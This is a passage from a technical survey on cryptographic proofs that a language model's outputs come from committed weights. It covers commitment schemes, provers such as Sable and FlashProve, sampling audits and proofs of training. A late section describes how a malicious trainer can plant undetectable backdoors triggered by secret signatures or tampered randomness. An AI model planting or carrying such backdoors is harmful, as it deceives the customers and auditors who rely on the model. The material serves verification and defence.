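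In the setting Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the verifier receives the input in an error-correcting code and can look up bits of a long proof string written by the prover. Once the input is encoded, checking takes time polylogarithmic in the length of the computation. But the prover must be unable to change the proof string after the verifier starts reading it, or it could make up each bit to suit the question. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this hard to guarantee over a network unless the verifier holds the whole string.

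The GKR protocol has no proof string. The prover must justify each claim about an encoded layer with a claim about the layer below, so only the encoded input has to stay fixed. For a neural network, most of that input is the same table W in every proof, so fixing W once can serve many customers.

### One query to a low-degree oracle

Chen and colleagues use an encoded oracle in a different way. They have an interactive argument for computations that query an oracle many times, provided that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. The circuit around the oracle must be log-space uniform, but it can have any depth, and the computation need not be robust. The verifier makes a single query:

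1. The prover runs the computation and records its S queries and the oracle's answers.
2. The prover finds a polynomial G whose value at i is the i-th query. It also computes H(z) = O(G(z)), where O is the oracle, so H(i) is the i-th answer. It sends a short commitment to each polynomial.
3. The parties use Kilian's protocol. The prover shows that it knows polynomials that match the commitments, and that the circuit accepts when G supplies the queries and H the answers.
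4. The verifier picks a random field element u, and the prover opens the commitments to reveal G(u) and H(u).
5. The verifier queries the oracle at G(u) and accepts if the answer is H(u).

For example, suppose the oracle squares its input modulo 101 and the computation queries it at 3 and 5. The polynomial G(z) = 2z + 1 gives these queries at z = 1 and z = 2, and H(z) = (2z + 1)² gives the answers, 9 and 25. A prover that claims the second answer is 26 must commit to a different polynomial, such as 4z² + 5z, which gives 9 and 26. If the verifier picks u = 10, then G(10) = 21 and the oracle returns 21² ≡ 37, but the false polynomial gives 450 ≡ 46, so the verifier rejects.

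If the oracle has degree d, the true and false versions of H can agree on at most S · d points. The prover's chance of escaping detection is therefore at most S · d/|F|, plus its chance of breaking the cryptography. The verifier's time is proportional to the combined length of the input and one query, with a factor that depends on the security level.

The commitments rely on the hardness of a lattice problem called short integer solution (SIS). Given a matrix of random integers modulo q, the problem is to find a non-zero list of small integers whose product with the matrix is zero modulo q. The argument is sound only against provers that cannot solve this problem.

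### Why the theorem does not cover a weight table as stated

In this theorem, Chen and colleagues encode each query as one field element and describe the oracle by a polynomial in one variable, whose degree must be at most a fixed power of the query length. A table of 2<sup>33</sup> weights has 33-bit addresses, so if the limit is the cube of the query length, the degree is at most 35,937.

A polynomial of that degree has 35,938 coefficients. At 128 bits each, they take 4.6 million bits, compared with 128 billion for W. A verifier could learn them all with 35,938 queries and then no longer need the oracle. A table that fits the definition therefore has a short description, and nobody has found such a description for a large trained network.

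Fitting an arbitrary table of N entries can require a polynomial of degree N − 1 in one variable. For example, the entries 1, 2, 3, 4 at positions 0 to 3 lie on the line 1 + z, but changing the last entry to 5 raises the degree to three. With log₂ N variables instead of one, a table always has an extension of degree one in each variable.

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to any database, such as the web, by converting it into a low-degree polynomial in log N variables. For a weight table, that polynomial would be W̃. But their definition and proof are for one variable, so applying the theorem to W̃ requires some changes.

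Keeping one variable and allowing degree N − 1 would preserve soundness but give the honest prover too much work. If the computation looks up each of the 2<sup>33</sup> weights once, H has degree of about 2<sup>66</sup>. Over a field of 2<sup>128</sup> elements, a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection is still about 2<sup>−62</sup>, but the honest prover has to commit to a polynomial with about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> coefficients.

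### Drawing a curve through the queries

A better repair uses a method that *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, by Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, adapts from earlier work. A query to a polynomial oracle in m variables is a point with m coordinates. Given n such points, the parties draw a curve g through all of them, whose coordinates are polynomials of degree less than n. Substituting g into the oracle gives a polynomial in one variable. If the oracle has degree at most d in each variable, the new polynomial has degree less than nmd, so a false version passes a check at a random point with probability at most nmd/|F|.

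Four things in the argument would change for W̃:

- G becomes a curve with 33 coordinates, and the prover commits to all of them.
- The part that uses Kilian's protocol has to show that the curve passes through the addresses the circuit asks for.
- Opening the commitments at u reveals a point with 33 coordinates and one value.
- The oracle must answer at that point, where the raw table has no entry.

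The soundness proof should then work as before, because it still compares two polynomials in one variable. With 2<sup>33</sup> lookups, H has about 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> coefficients, far fewer than in the one-variable version. The direct way to compute H is to evaluate W̃ at that many points. This would take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> steps, or 70 million times the work of the run, so the prover would need a faster method.

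For a dense network, the same oracle is more useful in the GKR protocol, because the architecture fixes all the addresses and sum-check reduces the whole computation to one point without a list of lookups. If the oracle is trustworthy, the proof is also sound against unbounded provers. The curve argument would suit a very deep computation, or one whose addresses depend on earlier answers, as in a mixture-of-experts network.

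### Settling a thousand proofs with one pass over the weights

The curve also helps a verifier that holds W and has many separate proofs to check. Suppose 1,000 GKR proofs for different texts each end with a claim about W̃ at a different random point. Instead of evaluating W̃ 1,000 times, the verifier can combine the claims:

1. Both parties compute the curve through the 1,000 points.
2. The prover sends the polynomial f(z) = W̃(g(z)), and the verifier checks that it gives the 1,000 claimed values.
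3. The verifier picks a random z, evaluates W̃ at the single point g(z), and compares the result with f(z).

The polynomial has fewer than 33,000 coefficients, or about 250 kilobytes. Over a field of 2<sup>61</sup> elements, the extra soundness error is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. One pass over 8 billion weights then covers all the proofs, an average of 8 million weights per proof. The verifier does not have to prepare secret challenges or wait for all the texts before the first proof begins. But it can't accept any proof until the final check, and if that check fails, it does not learn which proof was false.

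Chen, Chiesa and Spooner turn this method into an accumulation scheme. A verifier without access to the oracle can keep adding claims to a small record of two queries and their answers. Someone with access can later verify all the claims by checking this record. In their security proof, the oracle is a random low-degree polynomial, which also supplies the random challenges. W̃ comes from particular trained weights, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

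### Keeping a digest of the weights

A customer who does not hold W can keep a short string computed from it. In *Memory Delegation*, Chung, Kalai and colleagues (2011) consider a customer who gives all their data to a cloud provider and later asks for computations on it. The customer keeps only a short certificate of the data and must check each answer in much less time than it would take to read the data.

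For a neural network, W is the memory, and the delegated computation is a short program that runs the architecture on a text. In an abstract for Brown University's *The 44th IPP Symposium*, Feng-Hao Liu, who worked on these schemes, says the verification time is polylogarithmic in the size of the memory. If uniform circuits of polylogarithmic depth can do the computation, the customer sends one message and the provider replies with the answer and a proof. Other polynomial-time computations need a four-round protocol.

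A GKR proof normally has many rounds, but Goldwasser and colleagues describe how to reduce it to one message in each direction. Each of the honest prover's messages depends on only about log S of the verifier's earlier bits, so the prover can prepare a reply to every possible value of those bits. The verifier gets the reply it needs through private information retrieval, a technique for reading one entry of a database without revealing which entry it is. Soundness then requires that the prover cannot discover the hidden challenges, so it holds only against provers with bounded computing power.

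*Delegating RAM Computations* (Kalai and Paneth, 2015) improves on memory delegation for programs that read only part of their data. In the earlier model, the provider's work always grows with the size of the whole memory. The improvement makes little difference for a dense network, which uses every weight, but it would matter for a mixture-of-experts network that uses a tenth of its weights for each token, or for a program that looks up a few records in a large database.

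### Preprocessing the circuit

In a preprocessing argument, someone reads the whole circuit once and produces a short key for checking all later proofs about it. The circuit can be non-uniform because the key replaces the short program that would otherwise describe it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier in this model is efficient only when it can spread the initial work over many proofs. Their own offline phase for non-uniform circuits has a similar purpose, but it produces secret data that the verifier can use only once, whereas a public key remains valid after the prover has seen it.

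If the key for a neural network covers the full circuit with the weights as constants, the preprocessing handles about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> gates for one text of 2,048 tokens, and a longer text needs another key. If the verifier instead computes the wiring from the architecture's short description, only the 8 billion weights need preprocessing, and the result works for texts of any length. Even an irregularly pruned network can use the regular architecture, with zeros in the weight table where connections are missing.

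### Opening an entry or opening the extension

A commitment to the weights must let the prover reveal the kind of value the verifier needs. With a hash tree, used earlier for spot checks, the prover can open any entry of the raw table. If the hashes are 32 bytes, the proof for one of 2<sup>33</sup> weights is about a kilobyte long. A polynomial commitment is also a short string, but it lets the prover open the polynomial's value at any point of the field.

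The GKR protocol needs the second type. In the 2 × 2 example, the verifier needs W̃(3, 4), which depends on all four weights, so a prover using a hash tree would have to open every weight, even in a model with 8 billion of them.

| | Hash tree over the weights | Polynomial commitment to W̃ |
|---|---|---|
| What the prover can open | one weight | W̃ at one point |
| Size of one opening for 2<sup>33</sup> weights | about 1 kilobyte | about 1.6 kilobytes with the KZG scheme |
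| Openings needed to learn W̃ at a random point | 2<sup>33</sup> | 1 |
| Protocols it suits | spot checks, disputes between two provers, Kilian's protocol | GKR and other protocols that use sum-check |

Kilian's protocol can use a hash tree because the prover shows that it knows a whole table with the given root and that the network gives the claimed output using that table. But the proof must then also cover the hashing. Splitting 16 gigabytes into 32-byte blocks gives 500 million blocks, and joining them in a tree takes about as many hashes. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner note that proofs about standard hash functions take a lot of computation to produce.

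A polynomial commitment must prevent the prover from opening the same point to two different values and from answering different queries using different polynomials. Chen and colleagues therefore use an extractable commitment, meaning that any prover that can pass the opening check must know one polynomial of the allowed degree that matches the commitment and has the stated value. In their SIS-based scheme, the time to check an opening grows only as a power of the logarithm of the degree.

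### Opening the value 11

*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a multilinear version of KZG, a commitment scheme by Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. Someone first runs a set-up that picks a secret point. The commitment to a table is the disguised value of the table's extension at that point.

The disguise represents each number as an element of a mathematical group. Anyone can add disguised numbers or multiply them by known numbers, but recovering the original numbers is thought to be infeasible. An operation called a pairing lets the verifier check equations that contain products of two disguised numbers. The example below shows the numbers without the disguise and works modulo 101, which is far too small to be secure.

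Let the secret point be (7, 20). At this point, the four entries of a 2 × 2 table have the multipliers 13, 82, 69 and 39. The set-up publishes these multipliers in disguised form, so the committer can combine them with the weights without learning the secret point. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the commitment is

1 · 13 + 2 · 82 + 3 · 69 + 4 · 39 = 540 = 35

This is the value of the matrix's extension, 1 + 2u + t, at (7, 20).

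The earlier proof that this matrix turns (5, 6) into (17, 39) ended with the verifier needing W̃(3, 4). The prover now sends the value 11 with two further numbers, called quotients. The first is the change in W̃ when u goes from 0 to 1, which is 2 for every t. The second is the change when t goes from 0 to 1 with u fixed at 3, which is 1. The verifier checks that

35 − 11 = (7 − 3) · 2 + (20 − 4) · 1

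Both sides are 24, so the verifier accepts 11 as the true value. It then computes 11 · 9 = 99, as the sum-check requires, and accepts the output without reading the matrix.

To pass off the false output (17, 40), the prover needed the value 46. The left side would then be 35 − 46 = 90, while the honest quotients still give 24. A prover that knew the secret point could send the quotients 69 and 1, which give 4 · 69 + 16 · 1 = 292 = 90, and the verifier would accept. Whoever runs the set-up must therefore erase the secret point. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner call this a weakness of many efficient proof systems, because it is hard to make sure such secrets are erased.

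The same identity works for any number of variables. If τ is the secret point and r is the point to open, then

W̃(τ) − W̃(r) = Σ (τ<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>) · q<sub>j</sub>

where q<sub>j</sub> is the change in W̃ when coordinate j goes from 0 to 1, with the earlier coordinates fixed at their values in r and the later ones at their values in τ. In the version by Liang and colleagues, an opening contains one value of 32 bytes and one quotient of 48 bytes per variable. For 33 variables, this comes to 1,616 bytes.

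The published set-up data are much larger. For a table in 33 variables, they contain about 2<sup>34</sup> group elements, or 825 gigabytes. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 24 variables and needs only 1.6 gigabytes, and all matrices of that size can share the same data. This favors committing to each weight matrix separately, although the prover must then open one value per matrix.

### GKR-HND, a protocol with registered weights

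Liang and colleagues combine these parts in GKR-HND, a protocol for a modified transformer. Homomorphic–Nonhomomorphic Decomposition (HND) splits the network into a large backbone, which only adds and multiplies, and small modules, which compute everything else. The modified transformer's attention has no exponentials, and its activation functions are quadratic polynomials. The small modules supply scale factors, called corrections, for steps such as normalisation, which would otherwise require square roots and divisions.

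At registration, a publisher submits the architecture and weights to a trusted registrar, who checks their format, commits to each weight table, and publishes an identifier for the model. Each block (one transformer layer) has six weight matrices and two lists of normalisation weights. The customer later holds only the registration record, which includes the commitments but not the weights.

For each request, the parties fix the public statement before any challenges. It names the model and the request and includes the backbone's input X₀, the corrections and the claimed output X<sub>L</sub>. The proof of a block then works backwards:

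1. The verifier takes the extension of the block's claimed output at a random point.
2. Each matrix multiplication goes through the same sum-check as in the 2 × 2 example, with extra coordinates for the token. It ends with one claim about the matrix's input and one claim about its weights.
3. The prover opens the commitment to prove the claim about the weights, while the claim about the input passes to the previous operation.
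4. The last claim concerns the block's input, which is public, so no commitment is needed to check it.

Several operations often use the same table, which leaves two claims about it at different points. The verifier picks a random number η, and the parties run a sum-check on η times one claim plus the other, which reduces the two claims to one at a new point. If either original claim is false, the combined claim is true with probability at most 1/|F|.

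The prover proves each block separately. The verifier connects the blocks by checking that each block's public output is exactly the next block's public input. In tests on eight-token texts, Liang and colleagues proved all eight blocks of a model with 32 million weights and all 12 blocks of a model with 124 million.

The prototype replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes of the statement and all messages so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone. This is safe in the random oracle model because the prover must fix each message before it learns the next challenge. The commitments contain nothing that must be kept secret from the prover, so they remain valid for any number of proofs.

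The bound on a cheating prover's success has two parts:

(total degree of the checks)/|F| + (number of openings) · ε

where ε is the probability of opening a commitment to a false value. The first part comes from the GKR protocol and holds against every prover. With a field of about 2<sup>255</sup> elements, it is below 10<sup>−70</sup> even if the degrees add up to a million. The second part is small only if the prover cannot break the commitment scheme, so this is where replacing the true weights with a commitment weakens the guarantee. The use of hash values as challenges adds a further assumption.

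### Rounding in GKR-HND

The protocol also has to handle rounding, because the network stores fractions as scaled integers. Multiplying two such numbers multiplies their scales, so the prover must divide the result by the scale and round it. If the scale is 10 and a result is 237, the prover publishes the quotient 24 and the remainder −3. Anyone can check that 237 = 10 · 24 − 3 and that the remainder is between −5 and 5.

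Sum-check proves equations only modulo the field's prime p, so two different integers could look equal. Liang and colleagues prevent this with public limits on the size of every number. If both sides of an equation lie between −p/2 and p/2 and are equal modulo p, they are equal as integers.

This makes the claim exact, but someone must read all the quotients and remainders. For eight tokens, each block of the smaller model has about 260,000 public numbers. The verifier can give this work to a separate worker, as long as the worker and the prover do not conspire. The verifier checks the weight openings itself, so they do not depend on the worker. In the tests, checking a block still took about twice as long as recomputing it.

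### What GKR-HND leaves outside the proof

GKR-HND proves that the registered backbone turns X₀ into X<sub>L</sub> with the given corrections. This is less than the claim that the model gave a certain reply to a certain text. The proof does not cover:

- the step that turns the text's tokens into X₀
- the small modules that compute the corrections
- the final normalisation, the scores for possible next tokens, and the choice of a token
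- the conversion of the original floating-point model into scaled integers.

The corrections matter most because they can change what the backbone does. If all the corrections before a block's feed-forward part were zero, that part would add nothing to the output, and a correctly generated proof of this run would still pass. Liang and colleagues took the corrections from the original modules in their experiments. A customer needs another way to check that a provider did the same, such as running the modules or having a trusted party run them.

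The protocol also assumes that the verifier knows the architecture. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by representing a network as a graph of matrix operations and hiding the graph from the verifier. For M operations on matrices with n rows and columns, the prover's time is proportional to Mn², while the proof's size and checking time grow with log(Mn). With 250 operations on matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, log₂(Mn) is about 20. According to Cong and colleagues, one of the main obstacles for earlier systems was the lack of a succinct commitment to a full network.

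### The honest pass over the weights

Using a commitment still requires someone to read all the weights once and compute it honestly. If the model is public, the customer can do this and then delete the 16 gigabytes of weights. A customer who never sees the weights has to rely on a registrar or auditor. If the provider computes the commitment without supervision, later proofs show that it keeps using the same weights, but not that they belong to the network it advertised.

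The pass takes at least one group operation per weight, which is much slower than an ordinary multiplication. But small updates take as little work with KZG as for a verifier that keeps a running total. Changing the last weight of the 2 × 2 matrix from 4 to 5 adds that weight's multiplier, 39, to the commitment, which goes from 35 to 74. Someone must still check that the changes are the right ones.

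### Why a commitment cannot stop an unbounded prover

Many tables must share the same short commitment. Modulo 101, there are about 104 million possible 2 × 2 tables but only 101 commitments, so about a million tables have the commitment 35. One of them has rows (99, 2) and (3, 5), and it turns the input (5, 6) into (2, 45) instead of (17, 39). A prover that could find this table could use it to produce an honest-looking proof of the false output.

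These collisions still exist with larger numbers, but a prover with bounded computing power cannot feasibly find them, which is enough for an interactive argument.

How long this remains infeasible depends on the commitment scheme. A large enough quantum computer could recover the secret point from the published KZG data and then open any commitment to any value. Cryptographers expect SIS to remain hard for quantum computers, so a commitment based on SIS is safer for proofs that people will rely on for many years.

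## Judging a proof about a real language model

Several groups have built provers that commit to a language model's weights once and then prove individual outputs. An early one, *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), handled models with up to 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole generated replies. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced the prover FlashProve, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another and compared it with the rest.

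### Measured costs

The DeepProve row in the table comes from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, who ran several provers on their own machines. The FlashProve row comes from Solberg's comparison. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System and number of weights | Tokens | Processor | Prover's time | Proof size | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | under 200 kB | – |
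| zkGPT, 124 million | about 32 | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – |
| DeepProve, 270 million | 1,024 | A100 | 1,278 s | 18 MB | 5.1 s |
| FlashProve, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | 24 texts of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 19 MB per text | – |
| Sable, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, 32.5 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Sable, 30.5 billion (3.3 billion used per token) | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |

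These proofs support different claims. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, the rule for when to stop, and any random choices, which must follow from a seed that the provider did not pick. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the highest-scoring one after the text. Solberg adds that FlashProve accepts a reply the provider has cut short as a shorter reply. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models with public weights.

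Both recent systems prove the computation of an integer version of the network. Sable's version picks a different top token from the 16-bit original at 13.7 per cent of positions in a standard test text. FlashProve's differs from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. A provider often could not prove a reply from the original, so it has to serve the integer version to customers.

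Solberg compares speeds by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses. The result is 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve, and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on its dense model. Sable's figure for a single text of 4,096 tokens is 0.69. At that rate, a proof for the running example would take about 11 seconds, compared with about eight minutes at zkLLM's rate. Newer hardware explains part of the difference.

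On the dense model, proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the network on the same tokens. Pogorelec (2026) reports 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The bound of S log S operations gave a factor of 45 for the running example, so it predicts the prover's work fairly well, even though it leaves out constant factors.

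The verifier takes much longer than the theory predicts. The GKR bound gave an estimate of about ten million steps for the running example, a tiny fraction of a second, but Sable's verifier needs 19 seconds on one processor core for its shortest text. Much of this time goes into 4.2 million hash operations, which derive the challenges and check the openings. If the verifier instead computed the values it needs from all 32.5 billion weights, it would do about 65 billion operations, or 650 billion with the earlier tenfold allowance for field arithmetic. That would take about 6.5 seconds at 100 billion operations per second. At this size, the commitment may not make checking any faster than computing from the weights, but it does save the verifier from having to hold them.

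A customer who has the weights and a suitable graphics processor has little reason to use a proof. Solberg's processor processed the 4,096-token text in 1.86 seconds, a tenth of the time the verifier took to check the proof.

The company Attestable has announced better figures, but they are the vendor's own claims. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary on the August 2026 announcement, Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on one H100. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB long and take 157 to 648 milliseconds to check. If 53 tokens per second is the full proving speed, a text of 16,384 tokens would take about five minutes, not much less than with Sable, so the main advantages would be the smaller proof and faster check. Attestable calls the figures alpha results, and in its post it doesn't name the proof system,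 state the total proving time or give a security analysis.

### Spreading the cost of the weights

The weights are the part of the claim that no short program describes, so the cost of opening their commitments is a measure of what non-uniformity costs the prover. Xia and colleagues measured it in VeriLoRA, which proves one step of low-rank fine-tuning. This kind of training changes a small adapter while the original weights stay fixed. For a model with 7 billion weights, they found:

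| Input length | Whole proof | Opening the fixed weights | Opening intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 s | about 11.5 s | 6.2 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 s | about 11.5 s | 54.6 s |

The time for the fixed weights varied by less than 1 per cent over this range of text lengths. For a model with 13 billion weights, it was about 12.4 seconds at every length. This is expected with sum-check, because the number of points to open in each weight matrix does not depend on the length of the text.

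If a commitment takes C seconds and serves P proofs, each proof covers n tokens, and opening the weights takes O seconds per proof, then the weights add this much time per token:

C/(P · n) + O/n

VeriLoRA's one-off commitment takes at most 554 seconds for models of up to 13 billion weights. With P = 1,000 and n = 2,048, the weights add about 0.006 seconds per token, roughly 5 per cent of the total. With n = 64, they add about 0.19 seconds, or 31 per cent. Reusing the commitment makes its share of this time negligible, but only longer texts or larger batches reduce the time per token that the weights add within each proof. A provider that proves every short reply separately therefore repeats most of the work due to non-uniformity for each reply.

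There is less evidence for ordinary inference, but it points to the same conclusion. When Xia and colleagues doubled the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens in zkLLM, the time to prove one layer rose from 33.6 to 47.8 seconds. The share spent on openings fell from 35.9 to 25.5 per cent, so openings took about 12 seconds in both cases. Each figure comes from only one or two runs.

In Solberg's results, proving four texts of 4,096 tokens in one batch took 2.74 times as long as proving one, and only 2.15 times as long for the mixture-of-experts model. Each token uses about a tenth of that model's weights, so work on the weights, which the texts can share, makes up more of the proof.

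### Rerunning a random sample

A verifier that accepts a weaker guarantee can avoid most of the prover's overhead. In the protocol of Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider runs the network normally and commits to all its intermediate values with a hash tree. The client then follows a random path backwards:

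1. It picks one output neuron at random.
2. The provider opens that neuron's value and the values that feed into it, and the client gets the corresponding weights from a trusted commitment.
3. The client recomputes the neuron's value and rejects the output if it is wrong.
4. Otherwise, it picks one of the neurons that feed into this one and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

In the 2 × 2 example, a provider that claims (17, 40) instead of (17, 39) passes if the client picks the first output. If the client picks the second, it computes 3 · 5 + 4 · 6 = 39 and rejects the claim. In a network like the running example, a path through four matrices in each of 36 layers, with 4,096 inputs per neuron, uses about 590,000 weights, or 0.007 per cent of the table.

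The provider's extra work drops from minutes to milliseconds. The path test works well against a provider that substitutes a different model, because most of the intermediate values are then wrong. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check always caught models with very different behaviour, and several natural ways of forging the intermediate values also failed. These experiments cover only particular attacks, however. If a provider falsifies a single weight and computes everything else honestly, only one neuron in a layer is inconsistent with the true weights, and a path through a layer of 4,096 neurons has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching it.

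If other parties hold the weights, they can rerun the network themselves. In *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), several verifiers process the finished reply in one parallel pass and compare intermediate values at randomly chosen positions. The paper reports that this takes about 1 per cent of the processor time needed to generate the reply. The pass does about as many multiplications as generation, but graphics processors run them much more efficiently when all the tokens are already known. At least one verifier must be honest, as in a debate.

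*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with cryptographic proofs. The provider serves its usual floating-point model and later proves that randomly chosen blocks of the run were correct within rounding error. With the default settings, the proof covers 105 samples from each of three groups. If half of the computation in a group is bad, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>, and even a provider that tries 2<sup>64</sup> times has only about a 2<sup>−41</sup> chance of escaping detection. But a provider can falsify slightly less than half of the computation or of the generated tokens and stay within the limits. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent requires 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much work.

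### Which weights are in the commitment

Even a complete proof shows only that the committed weights produce this output. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) stress in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that acceptance applies only to those weights and does not show how much computing the provider did. A provider can therefore advertise one model, run a poorer one with the same architecture, and prove every output.

The software may not guarantee the link to the commitment. In the version of zkLLM's public code that Xia and colleagues timed, the verifier still accepted after they changed only the weights. This was a limitation of the code, not the protocol, but it removes the guarantee that a non-uniform claim needs. A buyer can test for it by changing a weight and checking that the proof fails. Solberg's tests for Sable include this check.

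With public weights, anyone can compute Sable's commitment from the released files and compare it with the one in the proof. With secret weights, the customer needs a trusted registrar, as in GKR-HND, or has to trust the developer. Trusting the developer can be enough if the concern is that someone else might cheat. Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that passes customers' requests to models and secretly substitutes a cheaper one. If the developer publishes its commitment, the customer can catch the routing service, but a dishonest developer could still commit to the wrong model. Publishing one commitment for everyone also prevents the developer from giving an auditor one commitment and customers another.

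A trusted commitment makes other evidence more useful. If an auditor tests a registered model for harmful behaviour, later proofs with the same commitment show that customers are getting the model the auditor tested. They do not show that the tests were good enough or that the model's answers are true.

### Proofs of training

Customers may also want to know how the developer produced the weights. A proof of every training step would show this, but it would take far too much computation for a large language model. VeriLoRA took 253 seconds to prove one step on 2,048 tokens with an A100. At that rate, proving training on 15 trillion tokens would take one A100 about 59,000 years, and full training changes many more weights than VeriLoRA's small adapters contain.

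*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. Because it does not prove the training process itself, the computation needed for the proof does not depend on the number of training steps. Xia and colleagues list a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and a 512-token input, and a checking time of less than half a second. The prototype's timings cover only some of the model's operations and use synthetic numbers. The proof also cannot establish which data the model was trained on, because a developer could reach the same score with data it promised not to use.

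*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that a developer commit to the whole training process and prove only samples of it. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, architecture and starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and an auditor's equipment records hashes of the traffic between computers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer proves that it carried them out as declared.

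According to the proposal's estimates, this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a roughly $100 million training run, and a working prototype would take about three years. These figures were not measured on a complete system.

Random checks work well against a developer that cheats throughout training. As in the audit of a model's scores, 300 checks are very likely to expose a developer that falsified 1 per cent of the updates. If it falsified only one update in a million, the chance of exposing it is 0.03 per cent. One falsified update could replace the weights completely, so the auditor would also need a limit on how much each update may change the weights, or some other check that covers every update.

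### Backdoors that no test can find

Even honest training on the declared data may not be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) showed how a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor that makes a model give the trainer's chosen answer when the input contains a secret signal.

The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one with the public key. The altered model activates the backdoor if its input contains a valid signature and otherwise answers as before. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who examines the weights might notice the signature check, so this version is undetectable only to testers who can't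 see the weights.

The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain methods that compute random features, which are randomly chosen functions of the input, and then learn how to combine them. The trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently distinguish these numbers from honestly generated ones.

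A proof of training must therefore cover the random numbers too, for example by showing that a public generator produced them from a seed the trainer could not choose. Publishing a hash of the starting weights stops the trainer from changing them later, but not from choosing bad ones in the first place.

The second construction does not cover transformers, so it does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in a language model from a person who has its weights. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan. However, removing a backdoor this way changes the weights, so the developer needs a new commitment.

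### Cheating provers that carry prepared data

A commitment also requires an assumption about the prover's computing power. Non-uniformity matters again here, because a limit on the prover's running time does not limit what it prepared before it started. Das and colleagues define a non-uniform polynomial-time algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time and receives advice, a string of polynomial length that depends only on the security level. A theorem should allow for advice because a cheating provider could have spent years preparing such a string, and a trained network acting as the prover carries gigabytes of stored data.

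A fixed hash function that shortens its input, for example from 64 bytes to 32, cannot meet the usual definition of security, which is that no efficient non-uniform algorithm finds a collision. Some pairs of inputs must have the same hash value, and some short program contains such a pair as advice and prints it, even though nobody knows which program it is. Theorems avoid this problem by using a keyed family of hash functions, with the key chosen at random after the advice is fixed. The advice is far too short to hold a collision for every key.

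The secret point in a KZG set-up protects against prepared data in the same way. At the point (7, 20), the earlier matrices with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (99, 2), (3, 5) share the commitment 35 modulo 101, and a prover could store this pair in advance. If a new set-up uses the point (8, 20), the commitments are 37 and 0, so the stored pair is useless. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, any stored pair has equal commitments at most at 2 of every 101 points. In a field of about 2<sup>255</sup> elements, this fraction is negligible.

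Practical systems often use a fixed hash function. Sable uses BLAKE3, which its security analysis treats as a random oracle. Its customers are protected because nobody is known to have found a collision. The mathematical argument is still useful because it can show how to turn a successful cheat into a collision or another specific failure of the hash function. A registrar could also add a random key for each model, which would make collisions found before registration useless. But the provider could start searching for a new collision as soon as it learns the key.

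### When the prover computes its own challenges

In most practical proofs, as in GKR-HND, the prover computes the challenges itself with a hash function. This method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, is safe if the hash function behaves like a random oracle.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard argument based on the GKR protocol. For every choice of hash function, they described a circuit about which a prover can make the verifier accept a false claim. The attack works because a real hash function has a short program, which the circuit can run, so the challenges are no longer independent of the computation they are meant to test. They also showed how to rewrite any circuit into one that computes the same function but is vulnerable to the attack.

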